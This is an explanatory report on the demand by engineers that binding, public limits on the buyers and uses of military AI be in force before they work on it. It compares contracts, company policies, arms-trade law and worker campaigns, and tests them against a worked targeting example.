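# Binding public limits on the sale and use of military AI as a condition for engineers' work

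## What are engineers asking for before they work on military AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use or build into weapons. It includes drones that recognise their targets, as well as general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, when officers use them to analyse intelligence or choose targets. Technology workers have argued over such work since at least 2018, when Google staff objected to Project Maven, a US military programme that applied AI to drone footage.

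The argument grew much larger in 2026. On 9 January, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its buyers to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). This language lets the government use a system for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. By May, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to such contracts, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had refused, and the department had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

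Some engineers and researchers will work on military AI only if enforceable, published limits already govern who may buy it, what the buyer may do with it and what the public is told.

### The four parts of the demand

The limits have to cover both sale and use. A limit on sale determines which governments and agencies may have a system. A limit on use, often called a red line, forbids the buyer to use the system for a named purpose. Engineers need both because a product's classification depends partly on how its owner operates it. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) applies that definition to the Altius, a drone from the weapons company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole attack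 by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. The drone is semi-autonomous only because of that procedure, so a ban on selling autonomous weapons might never apply to it, even if the buyer could later drop the procedure.

The limits also have to be public, because engineers who rely on an unpublished clause are relying on management's summary of it. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement at the end of February 2026, it released only some of the wording. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, pointed out that OpenAI had not identified the type of contract, and that without this outsiders could not tell whether its red lines were enforceable.

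A limit is binding if the company or the buyer cannot drop it at will and someone else has the power to enforce it. Google's 2018 AI principles met neither condition. They ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms, until Google deleted those prohibitions in February 2025. In April 2026, the press reported a classified agreement between Google and the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal, objects in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that its ethical terms commit nobody to anything because they state only what the military "should not" do.

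Finally, the limits have to be set before the work begins. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware at OpenAI, resigned over this in March 2026. She wrote that the company had announced its Pentagon deal "without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost" (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon*, 2026). The order matters because a supplier's bargaining power tends to shrink once the customer has the product. Tillipman explains that under ordinary US procurement rules, a contractor that disagrees with the government must usually keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money. The contractor may also be unable to withdraw. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to pull out.

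### Refusal, company policy and protest

This report uses "conditional participation" to mean agreeing to work on a system only if stated limits are already in force. People often confuse it with refusing military work altogether. One test is whether the buyer could sign anything that would persuade the engineer to do the work. Nothing the buyer signed would have satisfied the more than 3,000 Google employees who wrote to their chief executive in 2018, because they wanted a policy that the company would never build "warfare technology", according to Eaves (2018), in *Tech workers revolt*. Other refusals are narrower, such as the pledge by AI researchers never to help design lethal autonomous weapons, which Meyer (2018) reported in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*. The pledge ruled out that class of weapon on any terms but left other military work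 open.

Kalinowski, by contrast, wrote that "AI has an important role in national security," in posts that Michigan Public (2026) quotes. Her objection was about two uses, surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization, and how hastily OpenAI had dealt with them.

In practice, refusing military work and setting conditions on it can overlap. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the coming Pentagon deal. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their demand that Google "reject any classified workloads", which they called the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harm. They asked for a refusal rather than limits because they believed no limit could give them that guarantee on a classified network. Turner also signed the letter, a few weeks after drafting detailed terms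 on which Google could have accepted military work.

Binding public limits can also be confused with a company's voluntary use restrictions. In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* describes them as pressing their own employers to set the same limits. If the employers had agreed, the result would have been a company policy, which the company could repeal, as Google did with its own in 2025. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, made this complaint the next day while praising Anthropic. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), published by the institute, he argued that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's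 internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the red lines into law.

Protest after a contract is signed differs from conditional participation in timing and usually in strength. Days after the press reported Google's deal, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek union recognition, partly to end military use of Google's AI. They were trying to undo an agreement already in force. But according to Nolan, they also demanded an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, either of which could set conditions for the next contract.

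### Buyers, uses and disclosure

Engineers set three kinds of conditions. The first concerns buyers. The DeepMind staff, for example, want Google to stop supplying AI to the Pentagon and the Israeli military, whatever the intended use. The second concerns uses, such as a rule that no system may select and attack targets unless a person makes a real judgement about each attack. The third concerns disclosure, such as a yearly count of the times a company's leaders went ahead with a contract after their own reviewers had found that it broke the rules.

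The rule on targeting and the yearly count both come from *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), the most detailed text reviewed here. Turner drafted the 25-page policy while at Google DeepMind and published it after leaving. The Turner framework, as later sections call it, would let a company sell AI for missile defence and logistics, but would restrict its use in targeting and in profiling people from bulk data. Google did not adopt it.

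Few proposals meet all four parts of the demand, and the Turner framework does not. It covers sale and use, and Turner wrote it in time for Google to adopt before signing, but the yearly report would go to the company's AI staff rather than the public, and the company's leaders could overrule the reviewers. The Google employees of 2018 asked their company to "draft, publicize and enforce" its policy, which nearly meets the demand for publicity but leaves enforcement to Google. The open letter of February 2026 concerned two uses and provided for no outside enforcer. A statute of the kind Tegmark wants would, in principle, come closest to meeting the demand, since a law is public and a company cannot repeal it. It would still have to cover sales as well as uses, and an engineer who insisted on it would have to wait for a legislature to pass it.

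### Four routes to a military user

Whether a developer can keep any of these promises depends on how its model reaches the armed force. The model can take four main routes, which sometimes overlap.

The simplest arrangement is a direct contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. A developer in this position can negotiate use restrictions and object in its own name if the customer breaks them. Its day-to-day control depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model, it can keep a safety stack (monitoring, filters and access controls) that lets it see and block misuse. OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment works this way. In an air-gapped deployment, the model runs on a network cut off from the developer, who can't monitor it or switch it off. Even if the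 contract forbids the same uses, the developer then has no direct way to find out about a breach.

The model may instead arrive inside a contractor's platform. Claude runs on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the defence software company Palantir, and the Washington Post reported that it was generating proposed targets there during the 2026 campaign in Iran. A contract binds only the parties who sign it. Tillipman warns that when a contractor stands between the developer and the end user (the body that operates the system), the terms that matter may be in a separate commercial agreement between contractor and developer. The developer's own agreement with the government may then cover little of what happens in the field. To bind the end user, a restriction has to be repeated in each contract along the chain, usually through a flow-down clause, which requires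 each buyer to include the restriction in its own contracts when it passes the system on.

Armed forces also rent AI as part of commercial cloud services. In 2024 TIME revealed that the Israeli military was buying cloud computing and AI directly from Google under Project Nimbus, the company's broader deal with Israel. About 5% of DeepMind's staff then signed a letter of concern about Google's contracts with military organisations. Because a cloud provider runs the machines, it can in principle measure what a customer does and suspend the account. But it has to monitor the customer's use and know that the customer is military, which is not obvious when the buyer is a contractor or a civilian ministry. Turner's framework would require the company to have a process for identifying military customers and monitoring designed to detect serious violations.

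Developers have the least control over how a model is used when they publish its weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and retrain the model on their own machines. The developer can't suspend their accounts and may never learn who they are. It can ban military use in the licence, but it can't act on a breach it hasn't discovered. Armed forces are interested in using such models. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego described a memorandum in which President Trump had directed the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. If an engineer's company releases its weights, any condition the engineer sets can have little effect after publication.

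### Engineers who may not know that they do military work

This is harder for people who build general-purpose models. Eaves observed in 2018 that anyone who went to work for Raytheon or Northrop Grumman knew they would be building war machines, and that AI had made it less clear what counts as a weapon or a weapons manufacturer. An engineer who improves a language model's ability to plan or interpret images improves it for every customer, including some who may be using it to choose targets.

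Under an any-lawful-use contract, engineers may never find out how the military uses their work. Turner argues that the government will not call Google to say it has used Gemini in a bombing, and adds that even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school. Turner also argues that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", in reply to the defence that signing a contract that fails to prohibit autonomous weapons is not the same as supporting them.

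That answer is a reasonable one to give a company that agreed in its contract not to see how its AI would be used, but it seems less fair to a junior engineer who had no say in the contract. The unknown uses could also be harmless. The Department of War plans to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff, who will presumably use them for a lot of paperwork.

An individual right to refuse projects helps someone assigned to a drone programme but does little for someone who trains Gemini, because there is no separate military project to decline. The DeepMind campaign seems to recognise this, since its plans include "research strikes" in which staff would stop work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. But stopping work on Gemini holds back its use in hospitals as well as in armies. Military use can be limited separately only when the company decides whom to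 supply and on what terms, so engineers on general-purpose models have more reason than a missile designer to care about the conditions of sale.

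## Which buyers would be excluded?

A company that sets conditions of sale can judge buyers by their country, their human rights record, the purchasing agency's function or the war they are fighting, and the choice of test changes the result. For example, a border police force in a stable democracy would pass a test based on country but face extra scrutiny under one based on function, because its officers can detain people.

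### Countries, human rights records and named conflicts

Helsing, a German company that builds AI for weapons, presents itself as a supplier to democracies. *Dedication To Mission*, a statement on its website, describes "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for assessing possible customer countries but gives neither the guidelines nor a list of countries that have passed. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Helsing first relied on the Economist's Democracy Index, which dealt poorly with partly democratic countries and with countries' moral standards in war. The co-founders now make the final decision, and staff discuss ethics at company-wide workshops.

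An engineer who joins Helsing because of this policy is trusting the founders' judgement. Nothing in the published statement stops them from admitting a new country without giving a reason, so the policy is not a binding limit. Palantir, by contrast, told investors when it listed its shares in 2020 that it would not sell to the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders can more easily check a promise to refuse a named customer, but this one leaves every other government eligible.

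Human rights groups want suppliers to judge buyers by their conduct rather than by whether they hold elections, which are weak evidence of how an army will behave. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard, companies should investigate whether their sales could contribute to abuses. According to Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stricter arms controls, the UN human rights office told governments at arms trade talks in 2026 that holding a valid export licence is not enough to meet this responsibility. Several governments were wary of writing new guidance on this, in case it duplicated or diluted the existing standards.

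A stricter version appears in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, which digital rights groups and others signed in June 2026. The signatories want companies and states to stop supplying AI for choosing and attacking targets. They also argue that a company must not sign or fulfil a contract if it cannot meaningfully prevent or reduce the risk of abuse. This second rule would exclude some buyers with no record of abuse. A democracy could fail the test as easily as a dictatorship if it insisted on an air-gapped network, where the supplier could not monitor how the AI was used.

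Other campaigners name a single conflict or state. Nobody then has to rank every army in the world, and staff can quickly tell whether the company has complied. But the boundary can be crude. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft workers, calls in its *Microsoft* petition for an end to all contracts with the Israeli military and government for Azure, the company's cloud service, which would cut off a civilian ministry along with an intelligence unit.

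### What arms law already does

Governments have been excluding buyers of conventional weapons for much longer. The main international agreement is the Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in December 2014 and has 118 parties, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* page. The United States, where most leading AI developers are based, signed the treaty but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it.

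The text, which the British government published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), takes an exporting state through four steps:

1. **Check whether the treaty covers the item.** Article 2 lists eight categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Articles 3 and 4 add ammunition, and parts that give the buyer the capability to assemble a listed weapon.
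2. **Apply the prohibitions in Article 6.** The state must refuse if the transfer would break a UN Security Council embargo or another of its treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows, when it authorises the transfer, that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.
3. **Assess the risks under Article 7.** If Article 6 does not forbid the export, the state considers whether it would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime.
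4. **Consider ways to reduce the risk, then decide.** If an "overriding risk" remains, the state must refuse.

The ban in Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty is absolute, but it depends on what the exporter knows, and buyers rarely disclose plans to commit war crimes. Most difficult cases therefore fall under Article 7, which refers to an "overriding" risk without defining the word. A government can take it to mean that the risk may be weighed against the benefits of the sale. European Union rules set the threshold at a "clear risk" of abuse, which leaves less room for that argument.

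The exporter also has to find out who will actually use the weapons. In an end-user certificate, the buyer names the final operator and usually promises not to pass the goods on without permission. The exporting state's power to grant or refuse that permission is called retransfer consent. Some states, including the United States, also send officials to check on certain weapons after delivery. The treaty is less strict. Article 8 requires an importing state to supply relevant information on request, which "may include" end-user documents, and Article 11 requires states to act against diversion but mostly lets them choose how.

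The Arms Trade Treaty is weakest after the exporter has granted a licence. Under Article 7(7), a state that then learns something new about a buyer "is encouraged", but not required, to reassess the licence. In 2026, Control Arms used arms transfers to Sudan as a case to argue that a state's obligations continue after it issues a licence and that open-ended licences are inconsistent with this article. None of the specific recommendations that the treaty's working group then sent to its August conference addressed this argument.

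### Software, cloud access and model weights

All eight categories in the treaty are hardware, so a language model that proposes targets falls outside them. It would also be hard to call the model a component under Article 4, because having it does not enable anyone to assemble a listed weapon. Parties apply that rule unevenly even to physical parts, and Control Arms counts only 53 that regulate parts and components.

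Complete weapons can also fall outside the Arms Trade Treaty. Control Arms' *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement to the working group in March, warned that autonomous weapons and some uncrewed systems may not be covered, depending on how each state reads the treaty's categories. A conference report from Wilton Park (2025), a British forum for diplomatic discussions, was still recommending that states explore how to apply the treaty to emerging technologies.

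National export laws go further than the treaty. Many exporting states require a licence for software specially designed for military use, so a contractor's targeting platform may need one. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because its developer trained it to write code and summarise documents for anyone. The contractor's licence application might describe the platform in detail and mention the model only as a component.

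Cloud access is a further problem because export controls developed around things that cross borders, and a cloud customer can send its data to a computer that stays where it is. US officials have generally treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export of the computer. A foreign army can therefore use hardware that it might need a licence to import.

Model weights cross borders as files. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licensing rule for the weights of the most capable closed models, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The rule exempted published weights. Once a developer has published a model, there is no buyer to assess or end user to certify.

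Checks after delivery also work less well for AI than for weapons. An inspector can compare the serial numbers on missiles with a list, but copies of a file look the same and can be anywhere. Suppliers also have difficulty monitoring use. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the Israeli defence ministry's work on other companies' clouds.

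### The Turner framework's test for buyers

Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* classifies buyers by function, regardless of an agency's legal category. It applies if the end user "exercises government coercive authority over persons", which covers surveillance, investigation, detention, the use of force and depriving people of liberty. The test would cover the armed forces, the FBI, immigration enforcement and town police departments in the United States, and military, intelligence and police agencies abroad. It would also apply to sales through contractors and ordinary cloud subscriptions if the company knew, or had substantial reason to believe, that such an agency was the end user.

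The test excludes nobody by itself. It identifies the buyers who must accept the framework's two standards, on targeting and on profiling. A buyer would lose access to the service by rejecting or breaking the standards. If a buyer obstructed the company's monitoring, the company would suspend the service within 15 days unless the buyer let monitoring resume. But an army with a terrible record could still buy a model for logistics. An engineer who thinks some armies should get no help at all would have to add a list of excluded buyers.

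Two further terms apply after the sale. The first, a notice rule, would bar the contracting agency from sharing the AI with a government body not named in the contract unless it told the company beforehand. If the new body also had coercive authority, the company's reviewers would examine the new use. The notice rule is weaker than retransfer consent in arms law because the agency would have to notify the company but would not have to wait for its permission.

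The second term is a flow-down clause that covers the two standards. The company would also refuse to supply a contractor if it had substantial reason to believe the system would reach an end user who would violate them. Turner defines "substantial reason to believe" to include facts that should have prompted the company to ask questions, so a sales team could not protect itself by staying ignorant.

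### One model, three transfers

Suppose an American developer has adopted both an approved-country policy and Turner's terms. It licenses a language model to an American contractor, which builds it into a platform that helps officers choose targets. The contractor sells the platform to the defence ministry of a European democracy. During a joint operation, the ministry gives accounts on the platform to an allied force whose government the developer would not have supplied.

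| Rule | Developer to contractor | Contractor to ministry | Ministry to allied force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | Does not apply: a domestic sale of software | Does not apply unless the platform comes inside a listed weapon | Does not apply: the ally receives accounts, not arms |
| US export licence | Not needed for a domestic sale | Needed if officials class the platform as military software | Consent needed only if the licence treats shared access as a retransfer |
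| Approved-country policy | Contractor passes | Ministry passes, if the developer asks who the customer is | **Stops:** nobody consults the developer |
| Turner's flow-down clause | Binds the contractor | Binds the ministry, through the contractor's contract | Binds the ally only if the ministry passes it on |
| Turner's notice rule | Does not apply: no agency has signed | **Stops:** the ministry has no contract with the developer | **Stops:** the ministry need not tell the developer |

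The notice rule fails because it restricts "the contracting agency", and in this chain the developer has no contract with any agency. The flow-down clause doesn't solve this, since it passes on only the substantive requirements of the two standards. A drafter could fix this by adding the notice rule to the terms that contractors must pass on.

The developer might still discover the ally without being told. Turner's framework would allow AI for targeting only where the developer can still monitor use and suspend the service, so a new group of users might appear in the usage data. Without that data, the developer would depend on the ministry to report its own decision.

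Even if every clause worked, the allied force could keep its accounts as long as it followed the two standards. To deny that force the model altogether, the contract would have to name the permitted end users and require the developer's consent to add others. Arms exporters already know such terms, but a defence ministry may resist giving a foreign company a veto over how the ministry works with its allies.

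### Campaigns against a single buyer

Workers have sometimes tried to exclude buyers that neither the law nor their employer would exclude. In *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, Lazare traces the current campaigns in technology companies back to Polaroid. In 1970 a small group of Black employees learned that the South African government was using the company's equipment to make the identity cards and passbooks that enforced apartheid. They called for a global boycott and demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa, publicly denounce apartheid there and in the United States, and give its South African profits to the liberation movements.

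In 1971 Polaroid responded by requiring its distributors to pay non-white workers well and contribute to education funds for Black South Africans. The protesters dismissed this as public relations. Polaroid left South Africa in 1977, after the Boston Globe revealed that its products were still reaching the government through its local distributor. An AI developer's policy might fail at the same point as Polaroid's, with an intermediary that deals with the end user.

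In 1974, workers at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service engines from the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunter jets, which had bombed the presidential palace during the coup of September 1973. The workers had physical possession of the engines, which stayed at the factory until 1978, when someone took them away at night. For decades the workers did not know whether the boycott had made any difference in Chile.

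The campaign at Microsoft concerns Azure, a service that customers can use from anywhere. Hossam Nasr, an engineer who worked on Azure, helped start the campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, after learning that the Israeli military used the service. Microsoft dismissed him in October 2024, the day after he organised a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In May 2025 the company said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

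That August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. During the investigation, protesters occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026).

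On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told staff that investigators had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. The investigators used only Microsoft's own business records because the company had promised not to look at customers' content. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking that promise. A supplier that makes such a promise may therefore need a leak to learn that a customer has broken the supplier's terms.

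The campaigners wanted Microsoft to exclude a buyer, but the company instead enforced an existing ban on using its products for mass surveillance of civilians, which covered every customer. It continued to supply the ministry with other software, cloud services and AI. In an Associated Press story published by Manila Bulletin as *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), Nasr called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but not enough. An Israeli security official told the agency that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

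The work could also leave Azure. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Turner's framework might not have prevented the storage, because it excludes general-purpose cloud infrastructure and would have covered only the AI services.

The campaign helped change procedures. Microsoft promised stronger checks before it signs national security contracts and gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. But in December 2025 its shareholders had rejected a proposal to assess whether its human rights checks worked. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* also noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military data. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft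 still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that in August 2026 organisers were still demanding a complete break with the Israeli military.

### When an acceptable buyer changes

The Chilean case also illustrates a general objection to choosing buyers, which is that a buyer can change after the sale. Britain agreed to sell the Hunters in the 1960s, when Chile had an elected government, so Chile would have passed a test for democracy. A buyer's conduct can change even without a coup or an election. Within six months of signing with Anthropic, the Pentagon was demanding "any lawful use" terms under the same president.

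This is a good argument against permanent approval, but it doesn't justify ignoring who is buying. An army that already attacks civilians is a more certain danger than one that might do so under a future government. It would be better to make approval expire. Under Turner's framework, the company would license air-gapped models for 12 months at a time and could refuse to renew for any reason. For models that it hosts or can still reach over a network, it would keep the technical ability to suspend a customer within 72 hours. Microsoft has promised to follow political changes and review how its policies apply to sensitive projects as circumstances change. The Arms Trade Treaty requires less of states, but Microsoft can abandon its promise more easily than a party to the treaty can drop its obligations.

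Armed forces can reasonably reply that a country under attack can't plan its defence around software that a foreign company might switch off because it dislikes the new prime minister. Turner accepts part of this. If an immediate suspension would endanger personnel, the company could restrict particular functions while it investigated. The contract could also state which events would trigger a review, so that the buyer knew what would put its supply at risk.

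Some buyers will still insist on having their own copy of the weights. A 12-month licence then gives the developer a legal right but no technical way to enforce it, because the file keeps working after the licence expires. A developer can withdraw cloud access, which largely escapes arms law, more easily than a seller can take back a missile. Delivered weights are harder to take back than the Hunters, because those jets needed their engines serviced. A company that hands over weights is in effect supplying the buyer's later governments too, and should set a stricter test for those sales than for access it can withdraw.

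## Which uses would be ruled out?

An approved buyer can still use a system for something its developers would never have agreed to, so most proposals restrict uses as well as sales. The debate is mainly about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Turner all oppose both, but their texts would allow very different uses. Most of the bans on autonomous weapons would not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve, although officers reportedly used Claude this way in Iran. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for US lawmakers, says there was no public sign that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon.

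### Six hundred targets a day, or six thousand

Suppose an army uses a language model to search drone footage and intercepted messages for targets. The model proposes 600 targets a day, and an officer must approve each strike. Ten officers working ten hours a day can spend an average of ten minutes on each target. If the army later adds more sensors and the model proposes 6,000 targets a day, the same officers have one minute for each.

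An officer still approves every strike when the time for review is cut from ten minutes to one, but the approval means less. In ten minutes, an officer might check how old the footage is, look for signs of civilians and ask a colleague. One minute is enough to read the model's summary and do little else. A good rule on targeting should distinguish between the two cases.

### Bans on weapons that act alone

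Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without any human involvement. It expressly accepted partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, along with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also argued that such weapons need proper oversight, which he said does not yet exist.

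Anthropic's reasons for opposing fully autonomous weapons could stop applying as the technology improves. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable. An engineer who supports the ban because they believe no machine should decide to kill a person agrees with Anthropic for now, but might disagree once the models pass reliability tests.

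Both versions of the targeting example satisfy Anthropic's ban because an officer approves each strike. An officer with only one minute is arguably involved in name only, but Amodei did not explain in his public statement how to tell when a person's involvement becomes nominal, or who would decide.

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states permanently ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. The ban on weapons that attack people would remain even if they became more accurate, because the committee's objection is partly ethical. The committee would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch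 them off.

States are still negotiating over whether to adopt these rules, and would then have to interpret them. The rules would not clearly apply to either version of the example, since an officer selects each target. If one minute is too short for the officer to make a real choice, a lawyer could argue that the software is selecting the target and that the ban on attacking people applies. The Red Cross position does not specify when software counts as making the selection.

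### Rules that depend on the Pentagon's own policy

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The version in force when OpenAI signed its contract, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

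The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that a Pentagon official confirmed this when the 2023 version came out. It does require three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or ask the operator if it cannot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

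Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Software may still find the targets, rank them and bring them to the operator's attention, so the system in the example counts as semi-autonomous at either pace, if it counts as part of a weapon. It must still allow "appropriate" judgement, but under the directive one commander could decide that one minute is too little and another could accept it.

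The directive may not apply to target-proposing software, because it exempts systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring target-proposing software under the directive, but it would not settle how much time an officer needs.

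Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would define it further. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These features would help an investigator after a bad strike, but none of the requirements Liang lists limits how many targets an officer may review in a day.

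According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. "Meaningful" sounds stricter, but neither phrase specifies how much time the oversight or control requires.

Sources also disagree about whether the American requirement survived 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that the Pentagon's January memo on AI had apparently removed it. This seems premature, since the White House later ordered an update of the directive, and that summer Liang still described the requirement as established. The update is a better reason for concern. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision limited commanders'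 and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon depends heavily on government rules. The company's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

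Directive 3000.09 requires human "judgment", a looser term than "control", and it permits autonomous weapons that pass review. The contract's clause on human control may therefore forbid very little. Even if a court treated the two terms as equivalent, the Pentagon could narrow the ban by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the directive by date when it requires testing of AI in weapons but gives no date in the phrase about human control.

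OpenAI also relies on running the model only in the cloud, because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This would hinder a drone that has to work when the enemy jams its signals, but not the ten officers, who can sit at screens connected to a data centre. A further clause bars the model from taking over "other high-stakes decisions" that require a person's approval. The officers still give that approval at 6,000 targets a day, so the contract appears to allow both versions.

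The public knows less about Google's classified agreement. Google accepted any-lawful-use terms, and, as Turner objected, its ethical terms state only what the military "should not" do. That wording can be read as advice, whereas "shall not" normally creates a duty in a contract. If "should not" is only advice, Google's terms would rule out neither version of the example.

### A test of the officer's judgement

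Standard 1 of Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would bar a company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. Turner defines this phrase. Without that definition, "appropriate" would be as vague as it is in the Pentagon's directive. Turner wrote the standard partly to avoid weaknesses that a legal analysis had found in Anthropic's red lines.

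The standard requires an identifiable, legally accountable person to form an independent judgement about each attack. That person must consider the nature of the target, the risk to civilians and the law of armed conflict, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. The military must also name a commander responsible for the overall pattern of use. A system fails the standard if its speed, volume or complexity "functionally precludes genuine human evaluation", even if a person is nominally in charge.

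The standard covers AI that "materially contributes" to choosing targets, so a company could not escape it by supplying only one component. It applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. The protected targets include people, occupied buildings and vehicles, and infrastructure that civilians depend on, such as power stations and water plants. The standard expressly allows automatic defence against incoming weapons, logistics, and research that involves no use against real targets.

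The framework also allows intelligence analysis that "supports but does not replace human targeting decisions". A sales team might try to use this exception by describing the system in the example as mere analysis. Reviewers guard against this because they must treat ambiguous cases as covered by the limits, but the exception would be safer if it excluded software that produces lists of targets.

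Of these texts, only Standard 1 has an explicit test that could separate the two cases. The company's reviewers would consider the number of recommendations per officer (which rises from 60 to 600 a day in the example), the time available relative to the difficulty of the decision, the quality of the information, the design of the screen and the pace of operations. The system would very probably fail at 6,000 targets and might pass at 600.

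| Text | 600 targets a day | 6,000 targets a day | Who interprets the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban | Allowed | Allowed, unless one minute counts as no human involvement | Not stated publicly |
| Red Cross position | Outside the bans | Outside the bans, unless the approval is a formality | States that adopt the rules |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed if judgement is "appropriate" | Same test, with no set pace | The Pentagon |
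| OpenAI's contract | Allowed | Apparently allowed | Depends largely on government law and policy |
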